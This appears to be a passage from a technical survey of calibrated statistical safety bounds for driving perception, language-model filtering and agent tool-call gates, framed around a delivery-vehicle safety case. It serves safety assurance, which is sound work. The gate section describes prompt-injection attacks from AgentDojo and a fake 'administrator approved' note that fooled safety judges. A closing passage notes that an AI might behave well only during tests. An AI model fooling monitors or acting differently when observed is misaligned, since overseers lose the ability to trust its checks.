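The overall detection rate does not show the poor result in fog, but the 22 people in the fog data are too few for a useful guarantee. If the 22 cases are independent, the exact binomial method gives 95% confidence that the detection rate in fog is at least 9%. The Bayesian estimate depends on its prior when data are scarce. For example, the detector missed the only truck in fog at night, yet the Bayesian estimate of its detection rate there is 33%.

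These contracts count labelled people in single images. They treat every missed pedestrian equally, although Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a nearby pedestrian is more serious than missing a distant, hidden one. The method never discounts old evidence, so its estimates may be too confident after the detector's performance changes. Herd and colleagues also leave combining contracts across components to future work.

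*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) also adjusts confidence to current conditions, for a car that parks itself. It uses a Bayesian network, which models how conditions such as fog and lighting affect each other and the detector. Simulation runs help to set the car's operating limits. In the paper's table of limits, "fog" means visibility in metres. If it means the same in the learned rules, one of them accepts fast driving in rain when visibility is poor and rejects it when visibility is better. Engineers would have to check such rules before using them as contract assumptions.

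### From frames to encounters

As with distance errors, little can be inferred about whole encounters from a miss rate per frame. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of frames, and every encounter lasts 30 frames.

| Pattern of misses | Pedestrian missed in every frame | Pedestrian missed in at least one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between frames | 1 encounter in 10⁶⁰ | 26% of encounters |
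| All 30 frames or none | 1% | 1% |
| At most one frame per encounter | 0 | 30% |

Without evidence about dependence, the engineers can claim only that the detector misses the pedestrian throughout in at most 1% of encounters.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracking program loses a stopped car after nine successive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With a miss rate of 1% per frame, a 30-frame encounter has 0.3 missed frames on average. A crash requires at least 14, so at most 0.3/14, or 2.1%, of encounters can end in one. If the misses were independent, the probability of a crash would be about 2 in 10²⁷. Lowering the upper bound to the camera model's 0.05% without assuming independence would require a miss rate of at most 0.023% per frame.

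Real detectors have both brief and lasting failures. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that disappear for one frame between successful detections. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that misses are correlated because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and scene. In one of its examples, a car was probably missed because it was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser scanner's light.

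The length of gaps in detection can matter more than the overall detection rate. In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75% did not make collisions any rarer. Even at a low detection rate, the following car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

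Some safety requirements already refer to sequences of images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, allows a miss rate of 7% within 50 metres. It also requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the system miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. If the 7% also applied at 80 metres and misses were independent, a pedestrian would be missed more than once in 4.2% of sequences, above the 1% allowed. Depending on how the misses cluster, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 17.5%. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 aircraft taxi operations and derives what the model must achieve over repeated frames.

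The delivery vehicle's engineers could avoid the question of dependence by giving each encounter one score, the longest run of missed frames while the pedestrian is within braking range.

### The gap to transport targets

These vision studies mostly set targets of 70% to 95%, and 99% for some label sets. Even a 99% target allows 20 times the failure rate in the camera model's contract. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. At 20 encounters an hour, a 1% failure rate per encounter would allow one failure every five hours, which is 20 million times the road limit. Many detection errors do no harm, but the engineers would need a proof or an independent safeguard to account for a gap of that size.

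More calibration data would make the estimates of these failure rates more precise but would not improve the detectors. Another option is to add a monitor that rejects doubtful outputs. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, raised the share of people detected in COCO images from 64.3% to 84.5% by keeping only the images their monitor accepted. Catching almost every error is much harder. *TRIM* (2026) tested monitors for three-dimensional object detection, and the best had a false-alarm rate of 76% when it caught 95% of the errors. When catching 99%, every version had a false-alarm rate of 92% to 95%, so a vehicle that slowed down at each alarm would rarely drive at normal speed.

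## Measured results for language models and agents

For the camera model, the bound applies to an error measured as a distance in metres. A language model produces text, so engineers must first decide what a prediction set contains and what counts as an error.

### Prediction sets made of text

If a language model picks from a list of answers, the prediction set can contain the options that haven't been ruled out, as with an image classifier. For free text, which has no such list, engineers can sample several responses to the same prompt and return a selection that probably includes a correct one. They can also return a single response with the doubtful claims removed, so that the remaining claims are probably all true.

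The braking controller can use a set of distances by acting on the shortest, but an agent with five candidate account numbers, one of them right, can't safely pay all five. A set of sampled responses therefore suits a person who can recognise the right one. A filtered response can go straight to the next component if that component can handle missing information.

Calibration also can't help when none of the sampled responses is right. Suppose 300 of 2,000 calibration questions have no right answer among 20 responses. Even returning all 20 would then fail for about 15% of new questions, so a 90% guarantee is impossible. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this minimum failure rate from the calibration data. Its formula gives 300/2,001, but its threshold rule also counts the new case as a failure,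 so the lowest target failure rate the rule can meet is 301/2,001. The difference is 0.05 percentage points, which hardly matters here but equals the camera model's entire allowance.

Li and colleagues tested five open Qwen, Llama and Vicuna models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six question sets, including ones on medicine and finance. Coverage typically fell short of targets stricter than the floor, and came close to or exceeded the others. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but by less and less. Li and colleagues add that a user can take the highest-scoring response in the set. The guarantee doesn't cover that choice, because it applies only to whether the set contains a right response.

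### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto introduced the filtering method, conformal factuality, in 2024. For a model that writes short biographies, it works as follows:

1. A language model splits each response into small claims, such as "she was born in Lyon".
2. A scoring function gives each claim a number between 0 and 1, which is higher if the claim seems better supported.
3. For each calibration response, someone labels every claim true or false. The response's own threshold is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if it has none.
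4. The engineers sort these thresholds and take the one with the usual conformal rank. With 1,000 responses and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 901st smallest.
5. In operation, the program deletes every claim that scores at or below this threshold and joins the rest into a text.

Suppose a response has four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the third is false. Its own threshold is 0.70, and a filter set there would also delete the true claim at 0.60. A false claim remains in a new response only if that response's own threshold is above the calibrated one. If the responses are exchangeable, this happens at most 10% of the time, by the same ranking argument as for distances.

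The filter can meet this guarantee by deleting everything, because an empty answer contains no false claim. When the overall failure rate is 10%, the rate among non-empty answers may therefore be much higher. If the filter returns nothing for 60% of prompts, all the failures fall among the other 40%, and a quarter of those answers may contain a false claim.

A partly filtered answer can be more dangerous than an empty one, which can be safe if the system then asks a person. If the filter keeps a medicine's dose but deletes the warning not to combine it with alcohol, the answer may still cause harm even though every remaining claim is true. The guarantee also applies only to the list of claims, so a language model that joins them into the final text can introduce a new error. A contract for a safety argument would also have to cover harmful omissions and the joining step.

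### Filtering answers based on retrieved documents

Many systems retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the filter in such systems on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from a search engine. They assumed perfect retrieval, so the model always received a text that contained the answer or the information needed to work it out. The open models in the study came from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families and had between 135 million and 120 billion parameters.

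At strict targets, the filter kept few true claims, whichever scoring function it used. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. On the biographies, a 184-million-parameter model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim did at least as well as the general language models, with about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b per call. On mathematics, the general models kept more of the true claims.

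Chen and colleagues then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with distractors, which are plausible false claims. A language model wrote the distractors, and the researchers kept only those the model judged it might have produced itself. As the distractors increased, the share of fully true answers dropped sharply and fell below the target. The test measures whether the filter catches convincing errors, but not how often a misleading document would cause them, because the researchers put the distractors directly into the answers.

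Adding distractors to the calibration answers restored factuality to the target level if the share of distractors was at least as high in calibration as in the test. With 10% in calibration and 25% in the test, factuality stayed well below the target. With 25% in both, the filter met the target but returned many more empty answers, since it could no longer separate the distractors from true claims. An operator would also have to know in advance how common such errors will be.

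In another test, the researchers calibrated on 50 examples generated by GPT-4 and then filtered a different model's answers. Factuality sometimes fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Part of the gap may be chance, because with 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, true coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points even when the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. But the drop is in the direction the theory predicts, since a threshold calibrated on one model's errors may not suit another's.

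### Adapting the threshold to the prompt

A single threshold also treats easy and hard subjects alike. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, adjust it to each prompt. They train a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from the prompt's wording. For each answer in a separate calibration set, they divide the answer's own threshold by the predicted one, and they calibrate this ratio. The threshold for a new prompt is the calibrated ratio multiplied by the network's prediction. A bad prediction can make coverage uneven, but the guarantee of average coverage still holds because the network is fixed before calibration.

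The researchers generated 300 answers in each of eight subjects, such as cities and films, and aimed for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. The table gives the result for the subject that did worst under a single threshold, and the average distance from the target across all eight subjects.

| Model and threshold | Worst-served subject | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, single | Landmarks, 73.3% | 3.60 points |
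| Mistral 7B, adaptive | Landmarks, 79.0% | 0.87 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, single | Artworks, 65.1% | 6.45 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, adaptive | Artworks, 81.2% | 0.85 points |

These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. From split to split, the adaptive method's coverage of a subject typically varied by 5 or 6 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the single threshold. Someone who calibrates once may therefore see less improvement than the averages suggest. A separate threshold for each subject came even closer to the target, but this requires a program that recognises the subject.

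Both methods removed most of the true claims, about 82% of them from Mistral's answers and about 81% from Gemma's. The adaptive filter kept an average of 3.7 claims per answer for Mistral and 4.8 for Gemma, and a fifth of the answers still contained a false claim.

### Changed settings after calibration

The same model can produce different scores after an operator changes its settings. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the model's most probable answers. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested combinations of four temperatures and three number formats. Neither the questions nor the trained models changed between calibration and use.

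The experiments covered eight small models: three versions of Qwen2.5, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. In the main test, the deployed models ran at a temperature of 0.5 and 4-bit precision, with a target coverage of 90%. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Task | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
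|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14, sorting texts by topic | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth task, choosing actions for a phone, the average loss was only a few points.

Temperature causes this by changing the options' probabilities without changing their order. Suppose a model gives the wrong option a probability of 70% and the right one 30% at a temperature of 2. At 0.5, the ratio between them is raised to the fourth power, and the right option's probability falls to about 3%. The nonconformity score is one minus the probability, so it rises from 0.70 to 0.97. A threshold of 0.75 would therefore include the right option at the first temperature and exclude it at the second.

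Temperature probably accounts for most of the loss. At a temperature of 0.5, coverage on the exam questions with mismatched calibration averaged 64.8% across the three number formats, almost the same as for the 4-bit format alone. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either setting is enough to break coverage, but their averages include calibration at other temperatures and so don't isolate the effect of the number format.

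The simplest remedy is to calibrate with the settings in use and recalibrate whenever they change. If operators can't know the settings in advance, they can calibrate under every permitted combination and use the largest threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. Either way, the contract has to list the settings as operating conditions, but a company that rents a model from a supplier may be unable to check them.

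The test models named so far are all open models released between 2023 and 2025, and most are small. They are far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, so their error and deletion rates are weak evidence of how those models would perform. A stronger model should make fewer false claims, which would let a filter keep more text. But the empty-answer problem and the effect of temperature come from the method itself, so they apply to models of any ability that use the same scores.

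### Confidence during an agent's run

An agent's steps depend on each other, so good calibration at every step doesn't give the probability that the whole run succeeds. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with an agent whose two steps are decided by the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent reports 50% confidence at both, which is perfectly calibrated. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run always fails. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both cases.

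Multiplying the steps' success probabilities is correct only if each is conditional on all earlier steps succeeding, and the labelled runs needed to estimate such probabilities become scarce as runs get longer. The union bound still holds, but it is loose for long runs: if each of 50 steps has at most a 1% chance of failure, the bound on the chance of any failure is 50%.

Lin and colleagues also measured how well an agent predicts its own success. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 questions by looking up articles, with at most six steps per question. At each step, it output a probability that its final answer would be right. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

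The agent's average estimate of its chance of success was about 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, and two of them succeeded, but the agent's estimate there was still about 45% on average. Long runs tend to be difficult, and the agent didn't lower its estimate nearly enough. A monitor that relied on these estimates would interrupt too many runs at the start and too few near the end.

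Pooling all the steps hides this pattern because the early and late errors partly cancel. After a standard recalibration on the pooled data, the average gap between stated and actual success fell from 12.5 to 2.8 points, but at one step number it was still 26 points. A baseline that used only the step number had an average gap of 4.6 points, smaller than the gap for the agent's unadjusted estimates. An evaluation should therefore report the size and direction of the error at each step and compare the estimates with such a baseline.

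### Calibrating on whole runs

Treating each run as one case allows for any dependence between its steps, as whole trajectories do for a control loop. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply this to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the run's score is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T),

where T is the number of steps. The formula resembles a probability for independent steps, but it serves only to rank the runs, so the guarantee doesn't require independence.

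The system accepts a run if its score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise stops it or asks for help. A calibration run counts as a loss if it failed and the system would have accepted it. The engineers choose the highest threshold that conformal risk control allows. With 1,000 calibration runs, a target of 8% allows up to 79 accepted failures among them.

The guarantee limits the share of all runs that are accepted but fail, not the failure rate among accepted runs. These two figures differ widely in the paper's main test, in which a scripted agent answered questions from public text passages and used a simple counting tool. Halfway through, the researchers made retrieval and tool use much harder. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

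| Method | Runs accepted after the change | Accepted and failed, share of all runs | Failed, share of accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 43.6% | 35.5% | 81% |
| ToolChain-CRC | 13.6% | 5.5% | 40% |

ToolChain-CRC met its 8% target, but two in five of the runs it accepted had failed. Anyone who acts on accepted answers needs a limit on the failure rate among accepted runs, shown in the last column. Setting that limit requires a separate test on those runs.

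The test was unusually severe, since retrieval failed in 91.4% of tasks after the change. Checking only the final answer worked poorly because the answer could look convincing even when the evidence behind it was wrong. Calibrating whole runs was not enough either: with a fixed threshold, 22.9% of all runs failed but were accepted. The full method also gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones.

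Under such a change, the formal guarantee becomes approximate and needs an allowance for drift. In a separate simulation, Opoku and Banahene estimated a typical allowance of 67.5 percentage points, although the measured risk was only 0.3%. An allowance that large makes the bound useless, and they describe it as a warning, not a certificate. Their experiments used scripts and simulations, not a current language model, so they test the statistics more than the agents people use.

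The method also counts every stopped run as zero loss. This is reasonable if the run ends there or a person takes over. But if the agent retrieves another document and continues, the new attempt can fail too, and the bound has to include it.

### Certified gates for tool calls

A gate checks each tool call before it takes effect, which matters for actions that nobody can undo. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, separates rules that a program can check exactly from rules that need judgement. The gate can enforce a limit on total payments to each recipient with a running total and no statistics, if the recorded amounts are correct. A ban on emailing personal information needs a judge, usually a language model, to decide what counts as personal. There are some rules that no such gate can enforce. For example, it can't guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation,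 because the payment has already gone through by the time the confirmation is due.

A judge gives each call a score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but blocks more harmless calls. For a fixed set of calls and fixed information about them, statistical theory gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. Adding rules or combining judges can't get below that rate unless it brings in new information.

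To certify the gate, engineers calibrate its threshold on examples of violations. If a run has up to 20 calls and the target is a 5% chance of an unsafe run, the gate may let each violation through with a probability of at most 0.25%. The conformal rule then needs at least 399 examples to set a threshold that doesn't block every call. Calibrating on whole runs removes the factor of 20 and lowers the minimum to 19 runs. Both guarantees hold on average over calibration sets.

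A gate can meet any miss-rate target by blocking every call. Ray tested 23 judges on short descriptions of 97 user tasks and 35 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything, regardless of the judge's quality, because each calibration set held only about half of the 35 attacks and a 5% limit needs at least 19. At a 10% target, a gate based on Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless tasks. A certificate should include the false-block rate alongside the miss rate.

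Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without the gate would look the same for both agents, so they can't be used to determine how safe the gated agent will be.

To measure this effect, Ray ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates.

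| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% | 0% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% | 78% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% | 12% |

The stricter gate reduced successful attacks elevenfold, mostly by blocking nearly everything. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, it stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with it in place. The other gate stopped 29 attacks, but 22 succeeded only with it in place, so its reduction could be due to chance. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate in place as proof that blocking changes later behaviour, though some could be random variation between runs.

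Engineers can avoid predicting this feedback by keeping the gate unchanged and counting failures in fresh runs with it switched on. If the 949 runs were independent, 4 successful attacks would support an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate of attacks of the same kind, at 95% confidence. A different attack could succeed much more often. In another test, a 16-token note saying that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by 1 percentage point per call, the bound for a 20-call run rises by 20 points. Separate limits for recipients, passwords and other fields make a gate's contract more specific, but they depend on the same kind of scores. Convincing but incorrect messages from other agents can weaken a calibrated bound in a similar way.

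### Who supplies the true labels

The delivery vehicle's engineers can measure distance with a laser scanner, whereas for text, a person or another model has to judge whether a claim is true or a run has failed. A poor scoring model only raises the threshold, as a poor camera model does. But if a model supplies the calibration labels, the bound applies to whatever that model labels an error.

Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano to label claims. On a sample of 200, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. This supports the researchers' view that the model labels about as well as one student, but it also means they had no reliable ground truth to calibrate against. In several experiments gpt-5-nano had also written the answers, so it may have accepted its own typical mistakes. Rubashevskii and colleagues checked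 GPT-4o's labels on only 40 claims. Most of the disagreements were over true claims that GPT-4o had labelled false, which makes a filter stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues counted a response as right if a model rated it similar enough to the reference answer, so a response with one crucial number wrong could still count as right.

The effect of wrong labels on the bound follows from a simple inequality:

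P(failure) ≤ P(judge reports a failure) + P(failure that the judge passes).

If calibration limits the first term to 1% and the judge wrongly passes 2% of all responses, the true failure rate can reach 3%. Errors on single claims add up within a response. If each response keeps four claims after filtering and the judge wrongly passes 2% of those claims, up to 8% of responses can contain a false claim that the judge passed.

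To limit the second term, engineers need labels from a better source than the judge, such as people who review a random sample of the cases the judge passed. Suppose the engineers want a total limit of 1% with 95% confidence, and split both the 1% and the 5% chance of error equally between the two terms. The second term alone then requires 736 reviewed cases with no failures. Without the judge, they could support the same 1% limit by labelling 299 random cases by hand and finding no failures. It is therefore better to use the judge's cheap labels to choose the scoring function and threshold, then certify the fixed system on cases labelled by people.

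For some agent tasks, a program can supply reliable labels. It can check a bank's records to see which account received a payment, or run a test suite to see whether code produces the required output. These checks cover only the requirements someone wrote down, but their errors are easier to find than those of a model reading text.

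## Writing the bound into a safety case and reviewing it

Even with reliable labels, a calibrated bound supports only one step of a safety argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and an argument as the rule that connects a claim to evidence or to smaller claims. "The camera model is accurate" is not a claim in this sense, because it doesn't specify which observations would make it false.

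### The delivery vehicle's argument

The top claim for the delivery vehicle could read:

> With 95% confidence, at most 1 in 1,000 daytime encounters on the surveyed routes is unsafe, not counting brake failures or deliberate attacks.

Other parts of the safety case have to deal with the two exclusions. The table sets out what the claim rests on.

| Part of the argument | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
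| The vehicle stops in time if both errors stay within their limits | Braking proof for a speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of 6.5 metres | Theorem |
| The real vehicle brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared with negligible delay | Track tests on wet and dry roads | Measurement |
| The camera model breaks its limit in at most 1 in 2,000 encounters | No violation in 7,376 recorded encounters, which gives 97.5% confidence | Measurement; a theorem converts the count into a bound |
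| The path predictor breaks its limit in at most 1 in 2,000 encounters | The same recordings, with the camera model's own outputs as inputs | Measurement; the same theorem |
| Either model breaks its limit in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence | Union bound on the failure rates and on the chances of a wrong certificate | Theorem |
| The recordings represent operation | Route logs and fresh labelled samples | Judgement |
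| The recorded distances and paths are correct | Checks of the laser scanner against surveyed targets, with its maximum error added to every score | Measurement, plus a judgement that there are no gross mistakes |
| The recorded encounters are independent | Randomly chosen hours and streets, one score per encounter, no clustering by day | Judgement |
| Nobody has altered the recordings or the pictures | Signed files, access logs and a secure camera connection | Judgement |
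| A rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable | A decision by whoever accepts the risk | Judgement |

The theorems are the most certain parts of the safety case, but they apply only when their premises hold. If all 7,376 encounters came from one foggy week, the theorem behind the binomial bound would still be true, but it would no longer justify the 97.5% confidence.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, separates the reliability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. Its example is 95% confidence that reliability is better than "three nines", or 99.9%, the same level as the vehicle's claim. Under the proposal, engineers also record defeaters, reasons why a claim might be false, and what they did about each. Every judgement in the table needs such a record.

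### When doubt about an assumption outweighs the bound

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the recordings do not represent operation. Let q be that chance and r the rate of unsafe encounters if it is true. The probability that the next encounter is unsafe is then at most

(1 − q) × 0.1% + q × r.

This takes the 0.1% as certain when the recordings are representative. With q = 5%, the result depends almost entirely on r:

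| Unsafe encounters if the recordings are unrepresentative | Highest overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 5.1% |

If nothing limits r, the doubt contributes about 50 times as much to the total as the certified rate does. Ten times as much calibration data could reduce the certified rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the total would still be 5.0%.

Doubts about the assumptions also reduce confidence in the claim itself. The two certificates together have a 5% chance of being wrong. Four assumptions with a 5% doubt each could add 20 points, leaving 75% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 claim. This sum is rough because it adds a test procedure's error rate to an assessor's degrees of belief, but it helps show where to direct effort. Raising each certificate's confidence to 99.5% would take 10,594 encounters instead of 7,376 and add only four points to the total confidence.

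A fresh test reduces doubt about the recordings far more effectively. Suppose the engineers observe 299 randomly chosen encounters on the actual routes, and neither model breaks its limit. A vehicle with a high failure rate would probably have failed this test, so Bayes' rule lowers the worst case from 5.1% to just under 0.11%. But the test can't resolve doubts about the laser scanner if the same scanner supplies the new labels, and it doesn't cover next winter.

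Engineers can also limit the harm from a false assumption by halving the vehicle's speed, which cuts its stopping distance from 5 metres to 1.25. If it still brakes at a predicted gap of 6.5 metres, the two errors can add up to 5.25 metres before it hits anyone, instead of 1.5. Pedestrians the camera model misses altogether still need a different safeguard.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Some assumptions can be checked while the vehicle drives. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, do this in three steps:

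1. Prove that the system is safe if a set of assumptions holds.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded cases.
3. Combine the estimates according to the logic of the proof. If the proof needs every assumption, one option is to multiply them.

For the delivery vehicle, one monitor might estimate the probability that the road has enough grip, and another the probability that visibility is within the contract. If both estimates are 90%, their product is 81%. The true probability that both assumptions hold is between 80% and 90%, so treating them as independent does little harm here, but it could do more harm with backup sensors.

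Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They measured the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe runs. For Mountain Car, the gap was 28.5 and 24.1 percentage points for the two separate monitors and 12.9 for their product. For the underwater vehicle, the product's gap was 10.7 points, only slightly smaller than the best single monitor's 11.1. In both systems, the product was too confident by about 18 points in its worst range.

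The theory also gives little assurance at the vehicle's failure rates. If each monitor can be wrong by up to 1 percentage point, the theory guarantees only 97.8% when the combined confidence is 99.9%, even under the method's independence assumptions. Such a monitor can be used to decide when the vehicle should slow down, but it can't support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

### Calculating confidence through the argument

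*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to calculate confidence for a whole safety argument. In this form of probability, an opinion about a claim consists of values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Each link between evidence and a claim is also given an opinion about how far the claim follows from the evidence.

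In their worked example, every link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even when all the evidence has a belief of 1, the top claim gets a belief of only 0.86, because each step of reasoning adds doubt. With beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the three pieces of evidence, the top claim gets a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

The method treats an assumption as a condition on a claim. Engineers can keep the condition visible, as in "safe if the recordings represent operation", or combine the conditional claim with their opinion of the assumption to get an unconditional result. The conditional form is better for a reader who may disagree about the assumption, though the unconditional result shows how much that disagreement matters.

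A calibrated bound is easy to misread in this notation. After 7,376 encounters without a violation, the usual formula gives a belief of 0.9997 that the next encounter will stay within the limit. The confidence that the violation rate is at most 1 in 2,000 is lower, at 97.5%. An argument that enters 0.9997 as belief in the contract therefore overstates the evidence.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their operators for combining evidence assume independent sources, and that arguments often violate this assumption when several measurements use the same data set or model. The vehicle's two certificates use the same recordings, so their confidences should be combined with the union bound instead.

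### Updating confidence during operation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a system in use. The method attaches a safety performance indicator to a claim. The indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is a violation that counts as evidence against the claim. Confidence in the claim rises gradually during periods without violations and falls immediately when one occurs. The update rule deliberately penalises violations more than ordinary Bayesian updating would.

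One example is a detector of traffic cones in a driving simulator. In design tests it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. During operation, a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The program updates its confidence value after every ten frames. In simulated drives, this value fell after violations and then recovered slowly.

The choice of indicator determines what rising confidence means. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cross the threshold, so confidence in it would keep growing. Confidence also grows on an empty road, because frames without cones count as successes. The method assumes that successive windows are independent. It also needs the true positions of the cones, which are known in the simulator but not on a real road. For the delivery vehicle, an indicator should count encounters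 with pedestrians and use the same 1-metre limit as the contract.

Software can also enforce the links between evidence and components. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes attaching machine-readable safety assertions to particular models or other components. Formal rules combine the assertions as developers assemble a system, and the resulting graph serves as a safety case that changes with the system. In a case study of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, the prototype blocked deployments that broke a set policy. A delivery company could use such a check to stop a camera model from reaching the fleet without its own certificate. The check would not detect that the certificate was based on data from unrepresentative streets unless someone had made representativeness a condition and supplied evidence for it.

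### When to recalibrate or withdraw

A component update affects different parts of the argument depending on what relies on that component. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an update needs only local checks if the component still meets its contract, but a change to its interface may invalidate several claims. In the delivery vehicle, a new camera model affects two certificates because the engineers calibrated the path predictor on the old camera model's outputs.

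| Event | What it undermines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New camera model | Both component bounds | Run both models on reserved recordings before installation |
| New controller or higher speed | The braking proof and the match between recordings and operation | Redo the proof and test on fresh encounters |
| Supplier changes a rented model or its settings | Every bound that used the old version | Block the change, or use a fallback until the new version has a certificate |
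| New season or route | The match between recordings and operation | Keep to surveyed conditions until a fresh test is complete |
| Wrong labels in the recordings | Both component bounds | Check all labels by the same procedure and recount |
| Five camera violations in 2,000 encounters | The camera model's limit | Slow the fleet, investigate and recalibrate |
| An unsafe encounter with both errors within their limits | The braking proof or its model of the vehicle | Stop the fleet |

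A single camera violation doesn't refute the bound, because the bound permits an average of one every 2,000 encounters, or 100 hours of driving. At that rate, five or more in 2,000 encounters would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But a single unsafe encounter with both errors within their limits contradicts the proof, so it justifies stopping the fleet immediately.

Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier of a rented language model may update it without the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume that the model in use is still the one that was assessed. The evidence therefore includes a contract that fixes the version or a check that detects a change. If neither is possible, the bound may not apply to the model in use.

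### Guaranteed safety relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should provide quantitative guarantees with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper accepts either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

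The delivery vehicle's argument has this form on a small scale. The braking equations and the two error bounds serve as the world model, "the vehicle stops short of the pedestrian" is the specification, and the braking proof and union bound serve as the verifier. But Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and the recordings don't show how pedestrians will behave once they are used to the vehicle. In a similar example from the proposal, a driverless car's million safe test miles may stop being good evidence if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

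They consider testing alone inadequate for advanced AI, partly because relying on any test means assuming that its inputs resemble those in operation. An AI system that can detect tests could also behave well only during them. A conformal bound has the same weaknesses because it is calculated from test data. It can supply a number for the world model, but other evidence has to justify using that number in operation.

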